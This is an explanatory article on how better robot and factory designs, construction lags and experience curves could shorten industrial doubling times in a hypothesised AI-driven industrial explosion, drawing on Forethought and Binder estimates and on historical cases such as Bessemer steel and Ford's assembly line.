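# How Better Technology Could Speed Up an Industrial Explosion of Robots and Factories

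## What does it mean for robots and factories to improve while they multiply?

An industrial explosion is a hypothesised period in which physical industry grows faster and faster because automated machines can build all the machines that industry needs. Physical output now takes a few decades to double. During an industrial explosion it would double in a year or less, and later doublings could be faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses the name as a counterpart to "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to do AI research could improve AI very quickly.

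Machines already make machines, and the usual explanation for why this has not set off an industrial explosion is a limited supply of workers. The economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories can make equipment quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly, and extra equipment is of little use without people to run it. Rich economies therefore consume most of what they make. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts consumption at about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, could also run robots, factories could produce their own workers, and the supply of labour would no longer hold back growth.

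### What copies itself

Robots and factories would multiply as a whole network of mines, power plants, smelters, chip plants, machine shops, building equipment and robots, rather than as single robots copying themselves. A robot contains steel, copper, plastics, motors and electronics. Making the steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity, shaping it takes machines made of more steel, and the factory around them takes concrete. Forethought thinks individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves, and expects a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines until together they can reproduce the whole set.

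A robot factory that could double its output every month would soon use up all the motors and steel on sale. After that, it could grow no faster than the motor plants and steelworks that supply it.

The network can grow by making more copies of existing designs or by switching to better designs that take less time and equipment to copy. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly distinguish between automating production, so that machines self-replicate, and automating research and development, so that machines self-improve. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research and development would speed up the transformation but might not cause it by itself.

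If a network of robots and factories copies itself without changing its design, one network becomes two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals. Better designs shorten the intervals. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles, but acknowledges that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly and limit that growth.

### Growth rates, doubling times and payback

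Physical capital means the machines, robots, buildings and infrastructure that an economy uses to produce things. Imagine a fully automated settlement with $100 million of physical capital. In a year, it produces goods worth $200 million. It uses up $120 million of those goods in production, such as ore, electricity and steel, and spends another $10 million replacing worn-out machines. That leaves $70 million for new capital.

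If all $70 million goes into expansion, and new machines start work at once, the settlement's capital grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time is the time industry needs to double its productive equipment, and it equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. Here that comes to just under a year. (The rate compounds continuously, which is why 0.7 a year produces growth of about 100% over twelve months and not 70%.)

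The 0.7 figure is also the settlement's maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest growth it can sustain if all its output goes into more productive capital. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. If the owners consumed half of the $70 million, the settlement would grow at a rate of 0.35 a year and double in two years.

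Payback time is the time a machine or sector needs to produce the equivalent of what it took to build it. The settlement makes $80 million of goods a year after paying for its inputs, so it earns back its $100 million building cost in 15 months. It doubles sooner than that because the new machines help to build the next ones.

A short formula holds all of this:

g = (1 − a − d) / b

Here g is the maximum growth rate. For each dollar of yearly output, a is the value of goods used up in production, d is the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and b is the capital that production requires. For the settlement, g = (1 − 0.6 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.7. Better designs change a, d and b, but making more copies of the same design does not.

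### The baseline for existing designs

Available estimates put the doubling time with today's designs at about one year. Forethought reaches this figure by comparing the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the capital that produces it. Its note gives these as $2.6bn and $5.4bn for 2022, but both should be in trillions. Data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.68 trillion (in the public database FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series) and manufacturing's private fixed assets at $5.46 trillion (in the data company CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*). The note's summary table also inverts the formula, showing output divided by capital, though the worked examples correctly divide capital by output.

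Dividing capital by yearly output gives a payback time of two years. With compounding, the capital would double in about 17 months, ignoring wear.

Forethought then adjusts its two-year estimate of the doubling time. It puts human labour at "very roughly half" of the costs. Official data support this, with FRED's *Compensation of employees* series showing $1.25 trillion for manufacturing in 2022, or 47% of value added. Robots would probably cost less than human workers, and automated factories could also run through the night, which Forethought treats as the larger gain. Finally, it supposes that very capable AI running the machinery would cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less. That factor is a judgement unsupported by measurement, and without it the estimate would be much closer to two years.

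In the same note, Forethought uses a second method, which it gives less weight. A humanoid robot costing $100,000 might do work worth $240,000 a year, because it never stops and AI directs it well, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot population needs new factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one. Forethought calls the whole exercise rough, and the note's appendix ends with a looser figure, "on the order of a few years".

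Binder uses a more thorough method based on input-output tables, which record what every industry in a country buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and the entries for aircraft show how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. One can trace any product back to the mine by following these entries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the newest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

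These tables supply a, d and b for some 400 industries in place of one. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, solves the settlement's sum for all of them together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Now x is the list of every industry's output, and A, D and B are grids of each industry's used-up inputs, replacement needs and capital needs. The equation has one solution in which every industry's output is positive. This solution gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

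If labour were free and plants ran as they do today, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, a doubling in 1.1 years. The series then adds costs step by step, both for plants on present schedules and for plants running round the clock with realistic maintenance stops.

| What the calculation includes | Present schedules: growth per year (doubling time) | Round the clock: growth per year (doubling time) |
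|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Plus delays before new capital starts work | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Plus an illustrative level of consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Robots make surprisingly little difference to how fast the economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy as a whole still takes about a year to double, because robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in the mix of industries that grows fastest. Construction is nearly 20% and machinery 17%, and the time needed to reproduce buildings, machine tools and metalworks limits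 how fast the economy grows.

Binder goes further in the shorter essay and says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. The technical series does not quite support this. On present schedules, a tenfold rise in costs lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

The result seems to hold outside the United States too. Binder's series repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries with coarser data, but excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures look unreliable. Growth rates for the rest range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means doubling in 1.3 years.

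The one-year baseline describes an industry that has already reorganised around its own expansion, so no existing economy could start growing at this pace immediately. Machinery is about 1% of US output now, and the economy would first have to raise that share to the 17% that the fastest-growing mix requires. When Binder modelled that transition, total production took several years to double. Electricity generation doubled in about four years and then again in another two.

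### What the baseline assumes

Both estimates assume that AI already does the cognitive work and robots already do the manual work, but neither is true yet. In August 2026, Binder described robots that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and judged that AI systems were still some way from AGI. The argument is that the remaining gap is mainly in control, because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than humans for over half a century.

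*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. That seems right, but input-output tables contain no information about whether or when full automation will happen. A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly complained that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, warns against high confidence because such forecasts apply economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

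Partial automation is the harder case. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could take up the last one. This works only if they can learn the remaining task and are in the right place to do it. If the task requires a scarce skill, the shortage would come much earlier.

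### Where better technology comes in

The baseline holds designs fixed, except for the changes needed to automate labour and Forethought's allowance for better management. Better technology would change a, d and b. Simpler robots that are quick to assemble would need less equipment per unit made, and so might 3D printers, if one printer could replace several separate tools. Factories without people could do without offices and driver's cabs, which are now among the costs of production, according to a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Designers would also have to choose between general-purpose machines and specialised ones, which may be faster at a single job but would mean copying more kinds of machine. Smaller machines may be quicker to reproduce than large ones. The extreme case is atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of making large objects by controlling where individual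 atoms or molecules go.

How soon this could happen depends on how much of the work of invention AI can speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The paper predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Manufacturing requires many such experiments, because a new machine needs prototypes and tests after it is designed, and then a production line that can make it at the planned rate and cost.

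## How much does a better machine shorten the doubling time?

A machine that costs half as much to build usually shortens the doubling time by much less than half, because industry needs many other kinds of capital, and new capital takes time to start working however cheap it is. Further improvements may follow as production rises, and past falls in cost give a rough idea of how quickly.

### Robots are only part of the capital

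The automated settlement described earlier needs 50 cents of capital to produce each dollar of yearly output, and it has 35 cents of that dollar left for expansion. It therefore grows at 0.35/0.5, or 0.7 a year.

Suppose robots account for a fifth of that capital, or 10 cents. If their price halves, the capital requirement falls from 50 cents to 45, and growth rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to 0.78 a year. The doubling time falls from about 12 months to 11. Even if robots were free, the other capital would still cost 40 cents, so growth could rise by at most 25%.

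In general, if machines that make up a share s of the capital become k times cheaper, growth rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

By this formula, Forethought's claim that robots twice as easy to make would double the growth rate is true only if s equals 1, meaning that buildings, power lines and machine tools also become twice as easy to make. Even if robots became free, that alone would double the growth rate only if they had made up at least half of all capital.

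The real share of robots and computing is probably far lower. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with plants running round the clock, growth would be 0.85 a year if robots and computing were free, 0.79 at their expected cost and 0.46 at ten times that cost. The drop from 0.85 to 0.79 implies that robots and computing together act like about 7% of the capital, so halving their cost would raise growth by about 4%. With that share, the formula also predicts growth of about 0.48 a year at ten times the expected cost, close to the 0.46 from the full calculation with some 400 industries.

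If the settlement used up 10% fewer goods for each dollar of output, growth would rise to 0.82 a year, a bigger gain than from halving the price of robots. But any single saving has a limited effect. In a later part of the series, which allows for some redesign of workplaces, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy limits growth the most. Yet making energy free raises the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

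The formula probably understates the gain somewhat, because it assumes that factories keep using the same mix of equipment. If robots became very cheap, factories could use more of them and fewer conveyors or specialised machines. AI that could redesign robots could presumably redesign much of the other equipment too, and the doubling time would fall a lot only if both improved.

### New capital takes time to start work

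A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a new machine or plant and its first useful output. In a growing industry, the lag postpones output and also makes each new plant a proportionally smaller addition, because the industry was smaller when it invested in the plant.

Let g₀ be the growth rate without a lag, and L the lag in years. An industry growing at rate g was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL) when it committed the materials for today's new plants. Its growth rate is therefore:

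g = g₀ · exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth makes the earlier industry smaller compared with today's. With a lag of half a year, industry with g₀ = 1 doubles in 0.99 years, compared with 0.69 years if there were no lag. The doubling time falls to 0.61 years at g₀ = 2 and 0.26 years at g₀ = 10, so industry that is ten times as productive grows less than four times as fast.

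| Growth without a lag, per year | Doubling time with a six-month lag | After doubling productivity | After halving the lag instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 years | 0.61 years | 0.85 years |
| 2 | 0.61 years | 0.41 years | 0.49 years |
| 10 | 0.26 years | 0.20 years | 0.18 years |
| 100 | 0.12 years | 0.10 years | 0.07 years |

Productivity therefore matters more at first. A 1% rise in productivity raises growth by 1/(1 + gL) per cent, while a 1% cut in the lag raises it by gL/(1 + gL) per cent. The two effects are equal when gL = 1. With a six-month lag, this happens when industry doubles about every four months. If industry doubles faster than that, shortening the lag raises growth more.

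If the lag stays at six months, productivity must rise 2.8-fold to double the growth rate in the table's top row. Doubling the growth rate again takes a further fourfold rise, and a third doubling takes a further eightfold rise. If engineers could halve the lag with each doubling of the growth rate, productivity would only need to double each time.

A better machine can slow growth if it takes too long to build. Suppose a new design raises g₀ from 10 to 20 but takes a year to start work, while the old one took six months. The doubling time then rises from 0.26 to 0.31 years.

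Six months is a reasonable lag for a plant that takes a year to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. When the lags for structures and equipment are both set to six months in the series' full model, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.58 a year, close to the 0.59 given by the one-line equation above.

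Delays matter most for equipment that can reproduce very quickly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a hypothetical solar power system for fast copying, with panels that only need to last a year and no storage or long power lines. In 1.7 days, it would generate enough energy to build another system like it. Reducing the energy needed to the thermodynamic minimum would shorten this to 0.4 days. The maximum growth rate would then nearly quadruple if materials took no time to process, but would increase only by a factor of about two and a half with processing delays of one to two days. These rates apply to the power system alone, and the rest of the economy would probably grow more slowly.

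### How costs fall with experience

Products usually get cheaper as industry makes more of them. An experience curve tracks the cost of one unit against the total number ever made, and for many products the cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of that total. Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for the plot, whatever its shape, and reserves "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

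cost = c · N^(−w)

The cost of a unit is cN^(−w), where N is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast costs fall. Halving the cost takes 1/w doublings of N. According to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, solar panels became about 20% cheaper each time global capacity doubled, so their price halved after slightly more than three doublings.

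Forethought uses such curves to estimate how quickly an industrial explosion would accelerate. It has no trustworthy data for robots, so it uses figures from other sectors. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which collected data on 62 technologies, provides the figures for chemicals, hardware, energy and other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides those for agriculture, computer chips and the whole economy. The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

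| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | What has to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Units produced |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Units produced |
| Energy | 2–10 | Units produced |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Units produced |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research effort |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Research effort |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research effort |
| Robots | 1 | Units produced |

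Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. That range leaves out the slowest cases in the table, which include some chemical and energy technologies, even though an expanding industry would need both chemicals and energy.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues measure how much research it took to improve a technology, whereas the rest measure how many units industry had to make. Forethought acknowledges this difference in a footnote and assumes that robot research would double whenever the robot population does. Its middle estimate of three doublings matches the figure for the whole economy, so it depends on this assumption.

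The mismatch matters most for computer chips. If chip costs halved with every 0.2 doublings of output, each full doubling would make chips 32 times cheaper. A reader of Forethought's note disputed this, arguing that transistor costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of output, so halving them takes two to three doublings. The hardware data from Nagy and colleagues, which include transistors and memory chips, also imply a figure well above 0.2. The 0.2 figure, which Forethought treats as an outlier, compares improvement in chips with the growth of chip research, so it cannot show how much cheaper production alone would make robots.

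Experience is also measured by all the units ever made, including those since scrapped. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, by Forethought's count, so early growth would double that total many times. Industry has been making steel and machine tools for much longer, so doubling those totals would take far more new output. Robots would therefore probably get cheaper much sooner than the rest of the equipment. That would shrink their share of the capital and reduce the benefit of making them even cheaper.

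### Does production cause costs to fall?

A product can get cheaper as output rises without the extra output being the cause. Imagine that the number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years and the price falls by 20% with each doubling. These figures would also fit a rule that the price falls by about 7% a year, regardless of how many panels are made. Researchers call this rule Moore's law, extending the name from computer chips to any technology whose cost falls at a steady yearly rate.

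Wright's law and Moore's law give very different forecasts for an industrial explosion. If output doubled three times in three years, Wright's law predicts that the price would roughly halve, while Moore's law still predicts a fall of 20%.

It is hard to tell from past data which rule is right. Nagy and colleagues tested both by making forecasts from the earlier part of each technology's record and comparing them with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When production and cost both change at steady percentage rates, the two rules are mathematically equivalent.

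They also tested whether costs depend on yearly output, as they would if large factories were simply more efficient. This rule did slightly worse over short periods. They concluded that producers seem to learn from experience, but that economies of scale are important too.

The data also allow other explanations. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) examined 51 products and technologies and also found that the two rules perform about equally well. They point out that causation can run the other way, because lower prices can attract buyers and so increase production. Companies may also spend more on research when they expect high sales. Some technologies have improved considerably with little production.

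The cause of falling costs hardly matters for ordinary forecasts while past trends continue. It would matter in an industrial explosion, which would break those trends by making production grow much faster than before. If research is the main cause, AI could start lowering costs before the robot population had grown much. If improvements mostly need time, for example to test new equipment, rapid production would help less than Forethought expects.

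### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

Experience curves come from industries run by people, but a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might learn more from each machine it builds. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, raised this possibility in an online discussion of Forethought's note. He expected a superintelligence to need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so its costs would fall more with each doubling of production.

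Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note, expected a one-time gain instead. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every robot, it would learn as much from ten robots as human engineers learn from a hundred. Costs would drop suddenly when AI took over from human engineers, then keep falling at the same rate per doubling as before. If human engineers would reach monthly doublings with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach them with 10 billion.

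Under Wright's law, the size of this jump depends on how quickly costs fall as cumulative production grows. If costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production, a tenfold increase in production cuts the cost of machines by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 if halving takes five doublings.

Kokotajlo asked whether the same would hold for ten-year-olds making robots, which would mean they needed only ten times as much practice as professional engineers. Davidson thought the children might stop improving much sooner, and suggested that people could likewise reach a limit that a superintelligence would pass. But he questioned whether a superintelligence's curve would stay steeper while both kept improving. That would require its advantage per robot to grow from perhaps tenfold to more than a thousandfold, and he saw no clear reason why it would.

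Kokotajlo replied that advantages this large are plausible, since modern engineers can use physics to build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier societies might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson conceded that a superintelligence might discover better ways of doing research, much as people discovered the scientific method. Its advantage could then reach 10,000-fold, and might grow gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

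Davidson's reasoning holds if the advantage stays constant, but no one has data on whether it would. The difference between a large one-time gain and a steeper curve matters more over many doublings than over the first few, when the two could look much alike.

### How far could the acceleration go?

Suppose industry starts with a doubling time of one year, and its growth rate doubles after every n doublings in size. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before by a constant factor, and the total time for all of them, however many there are, is:

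1 / (1 − 2^(−1/n)) years

Industry would become infinitely large after 2 years for n = 1, 4.8 years for n = 3 and 7.7 years for n = 5. This is impossible, so the pattern has to break down at some physical limit.

A fixed lag would slow the acceleration well before then. If industry starts with a one-year doubling time and n = 1, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours with no lag and a month with a six-month lag. Later doublings still get shorter with the lag, but too slowly for industry to become infinite in a finite time.

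Forethought also estimates how short the doubling time could become before robots run out of energy. It assumes that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 10,000 terawatts. At 100 watts each, roughly the power a human body uses, that would support 100 trillion robots. This is about a billion times the number of humanoids made so far, and reaching it would take about 30 doublings.

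The arithmetic is correct. Over 30 doublings, a one-year doubling time falls to six days for n = 5 and nine hours for n = 3. For n = 1 it falls to 0.03 seconds, which no factory could achieve. Forethought uses these results to argue that doubling times of days or weeks are within reach, and it takes that figure from how quickly animals reproduce.

The 30 doublings apply only to humanoid robots, which start from almost nothing. The world already uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, so reaching 10,000 would take only a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. Even that may be too many, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* associates covering all the world's land with its solar design with about 6,000 terawatts. If industry as a whole can grow only as much as its energy supply, the doubling time falls much less:

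| Assumption | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 doublings, no lag | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours | 6 days |
| 30 doublings, six-month lag | 7 days | 27 days | 50 days |
| 9 doublings, no lag | 18 hours | 46 days | 105 days |
| 9 doublings, six-month lag | 31 days | 107 days | 162 days |

Builders would surely try to shorten a six-month lag as growth accelerated, so the rows that include one are probably too pessimistic. But every row assumes that all capital improves at the same rate, and Forethought cautions that factories and infrastructure may not keep up with robots.

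The historical records are also very short for such a long extrapolation. Those that Nagy and colleagues used cover between 10 and 39 years. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar power would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

Lafond and colleagues show that if experience grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of years of data and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The τ²/m term, which grows with the square of τ, comes from uncertainty about how steep the curve is. It makes up about nine-tenths of the error when τ is ten times m. In Forethought's calculation, changing the steepness from n = 3 to n = 5 makes the final doubling time about 16 times longer.

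## What did past changes of manufacturing process achieve, and how long did they take?

Experience curves combine many small improvements with occasional changes to the whole manufacturing method. In the best-known cases, a new method raised the output of the step it replaced by anywhere from a fifth to many times the previous level. Engineers often needed several years to make the new method reliable, and other factories could take decades to adopt it.

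### How new processes raised output

In the early 1850s, steel was a luxury because workers made it in tiny batches. They refined brittle pig iron into wrought iron, baked that with charcoal for days to add carbon, and remelted it in crucibles. The inventor Henry Bessemer recalls in his autobiography that steelmakers in Sheffield needed 14 or 15 days to turn pig iron into 40 or 50 pounds of steel. Bessemer's process blew cold air through molten pig iron. Oxygen in the air burned off the carbon and silicon, releasing enough heat to keep the metal liquid without added fuel.

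In 1856 Bessemer claimed that his new converter treated 800 pounds of metal in 30 minutes. According to Bishop, in *The Beginnings of Cheap Steel*, a puddling furnace, the usual equipment for refining iron, handled 500 pounds in two hours. By these figures, the converter was about six times as fast. It still worked in batches, but a batch no longer had to be small enough for a worker to stir and lift. Bessemer's later converters took five tons at a time.

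Larger, hotter furnaces transformed iron smelting. Charcoal crumbles under its own weight, which limited the height of blast furnaces until Abraham Darby switched to coke, a stronger fuel made from coal, in the early 1700s. A bigger furnace also burns hotter, because the heat it produces grows with its volume while the heat it loses grows with its surface area. *The Rise of Steel, Part I* reports that British output of cast iron rose from about 20,000 tons in 1720 to more than 250,000 in 1806. At a later stage of production, grooved rollers could shape iron bars 15 times as fast as a hammer.

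Float glass eliminated the need for grinding and polishing. Rollers left marks on plate glass that manufacturers had to grind and polish away, and the grinding removed 20% of the glass, according to Time's *Britain*. In the 1950s, Alastair Pilkington of the British glassmaker Pilkington Brothers developed a way to float a continuous ribbon of molten glass on molten tin. According to Palucka, the glass surface becomes smooth after about a minute at 1,050°C, and once the ribbon has cooled to 600°C, machines can lift it off the tin without damaging it.

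Other changes divided the work so that many steps could happen at once. Britain's Royal Navy needed about 100,000 wooden pulley blocks a year for its sailing ships. Marc Brunel designed a series of machines for the block mills at Portsmouth. Each machine did one job and passed the block to the next. The Science Museum Group's *Shaping machine, yard No. 1906* calls this the first integrated system for quantity production. Grace's Guide records that the mills made 130,000 blocks in 1808.

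Ford did the same for assembly in 1913. One worker had needed about 20 minutes to put together a flywheel magneto, part of the Model T's electrical system. *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant* recounts that Ford divided the job among 29 workers, which cut the time to 13 minutes and eventually to five. By then, according to Assembly Magazine, a chain moved the magnetos past 14 workers, who made 1,335 a day.

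The five minutes are a measure of labour. Over an eight-hour day, 14 workers making 1,335 magnetos spend five worker-minutes on each, but a finished one leaves the line every 22 seconds. Ford's best-known figure also measures labour. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, from the museum The Henry Ford, describes assembly lines that finished a Model T every 93 minutes, compared with 12½ hours per car before. History.com's *Moving assembly line debuts at Ford factory* (2010) gives the figure as 93 man-minutes, which must be right, because The Henry Ford's *K-12 Research Guide* says that three lines assembled more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, or about one every 24 seconds. So the labour needed for final assembly fell to an eighth of what it had been.

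Factories could also gain by rearranging the machines they had. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Giving each machine its own electric motor, known as unit drive, made the shafts unnecessary. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, use overhead cranes anywhere and extend the building without stopping production.

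Electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a summary of manufacturers' reports from 1901 cited in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Savings on power mattered much less, because driving the machinery accounted for under a tenth of production costs.

| Process | What limited output | What changed | Output before and after | From first working version to wide use | Main causes of delay |
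|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke smelting | Charcoal supply and furnace height | Coke allowed taller, hotter furnaces | British cast iron: 20,000 tons in 1720, over 250,000 in 1806 | Early 1700s to 1780s in Britain | Sulphur in the iron |
| Portsmouth block mills | Shaping by hand | A sequence of single-purpose machines | 130,000 blocks in 1808 (no earlier figure) | 1803 to 1807, at one site | Changes to machines and layout |
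| Bessemer steel | Small batches | Air blown through molten iron | 250 pounds an hour per puddling furnace, 1,600 per early converter | 1856 to about 1870 in US steelmaking | Phosphorus, then disbelief |
| Electric unit drive | Overhead shafts and belts | A motor for each machine | 20–30% more from the same plant | 1890s to 1920s | Old plants, unsuitable machine tools, little cheap power |
| Moving assembly line | Building each car in one place | Cars moved past workers | 12½ hours of labour per chassis, then 93 minutes | 1913 to 1914 at Ford, 1920s elsewhere | Few at Ford |
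| Float glass | Grinding and polishing | Glass formed on molten tin | Saved the 20% lost in grinding | 1952 to late 1960s | Flaws in continuous production |

### Output per worker and output per machine

Ford's figures measure the increase in output per worker, but the doubling time depends on output per unit of capital. In a fully automated factory, robots would do the assembly, so a better layout would reduce the number of robots needed, not the number of workers. Since robots and computing are probably equivalent to only about 7% of all capital, growth would rise by less than 7% even if every industry cut its use of them to an eighth.

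Getting 25% more output from the same machines matters more here than Ford's eightfold gain. If every industry managed it, capital per unit of output would fall by a fifth, the growth rate would rise by about 25%, and a one-year doubling time would shorten to less than ten months, ignoring construction lags.

The float glass process probably saved both labour and capital. It made the grinding and polishing machines unnecessary, and if they had been removing a fifth of the glass, each furnace could supply 25% more finished glass.

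Bessemer's converter probably saved capital too, though the evidence is financial. Over 14 years, the partners in Bessemer's Sheffield steelworks made 81 times the money they had put in, an average of nearly six times their investment each year. But they sold at prices set by the much slower crucible process, so their profits are weak evidence of how quickly a steelworks could produce enough to build another.

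Across US manufacturing, output per worker and output per unit of capital moved in opposite directions for decades. Devine reproduces estimates by the economist John Kendrick:

| Year | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |
| 1948 | 446 | 114 |

Between 1879 and 1919, a period that included the spread of Bessemer steel and Ford's first assembly lines, output per hour nearly doubled while output per unit of capital halved. Part of that fall presumably came from machines taking over work from people. In an economy where robots already did the work, the same change would replace one kind of capital with another, so the fall overstates how much such changes would slow robots and factories in copying themselves. It still shows that decades of famous inventions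 need not reduce the capital industry needs per unit of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that the US economy's maximum self-reproduction rate has fallen since 1947.

In the 1920s, by contrast, output per unit of capital rose by 52%, which would cut the doubling time by about a third if nothing else changed. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that capital needs fell relative to output in all but two of 17 major industry groups. They attribute much of this to electrification. Electric motors removed the need for heavy shafts, so factory buildings could be lighter, materials moved through them faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the others. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more. But David and Wright also credit higher wages and a more stable workforce, so electric motors can't explain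 the whole 52%.

### Waiting for new factories

Factories probably began using electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, nearly 40 years before these gains appeared. Many early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later, they used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

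The economic historian Paul David argues that companies needed new plants to get the full gains. Replacing factories designed for steam or water power was unprofitable while they still worked, and adding motors to them captured only some of the benefits. When companies invested in new plants during the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive from the start. David and Wright report that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

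If old plants were the main obstacle, new processes would spread much faster in an industrial explosion. US manufacturing capital grew by only 8% between 1919 and 1929, so factories had to adopt unit drive largely by replacing existing capital. In an industry that doubled every year, half of all capital would be less than a year old, and seven-eighths would be less than three years old.

But Kendrick's estimates suggest that old plants were only part of the problem, because new capital wasn't bringing the gains either. Manufacturing capital grew by 71% between 1909 and 1919, so at least two-fifths of the capital in 1919 was less than ten years old. Yet output per unit of capital fell by 18% over that decade.

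Devine's history gives some reasons why the switch to unit drive was slow. Toolmakers had long designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted just 30% of their products for unit drive. Electricity from utilities was not widely available until the 1910s. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas machines sharing a motor did not all peak at once. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the operating conditions.

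New factories would appear quickly in an industrial explosion, but they might gain little from a new process until their suppliers had changed too. AI might shorten this wait by redesigning motors, machine tools and buildings together.

Ford's assembly line shows how quickly a process can spread inside a company that controls its own layout. Ford went from a crude magneto line in April 1913 to three chassis lines a year later. David and Wright note that other companies adopted the assembly line rapidly in the 1920s, partly because Ford openly explained how it worked.

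### Which delays could better reasoning have removed?

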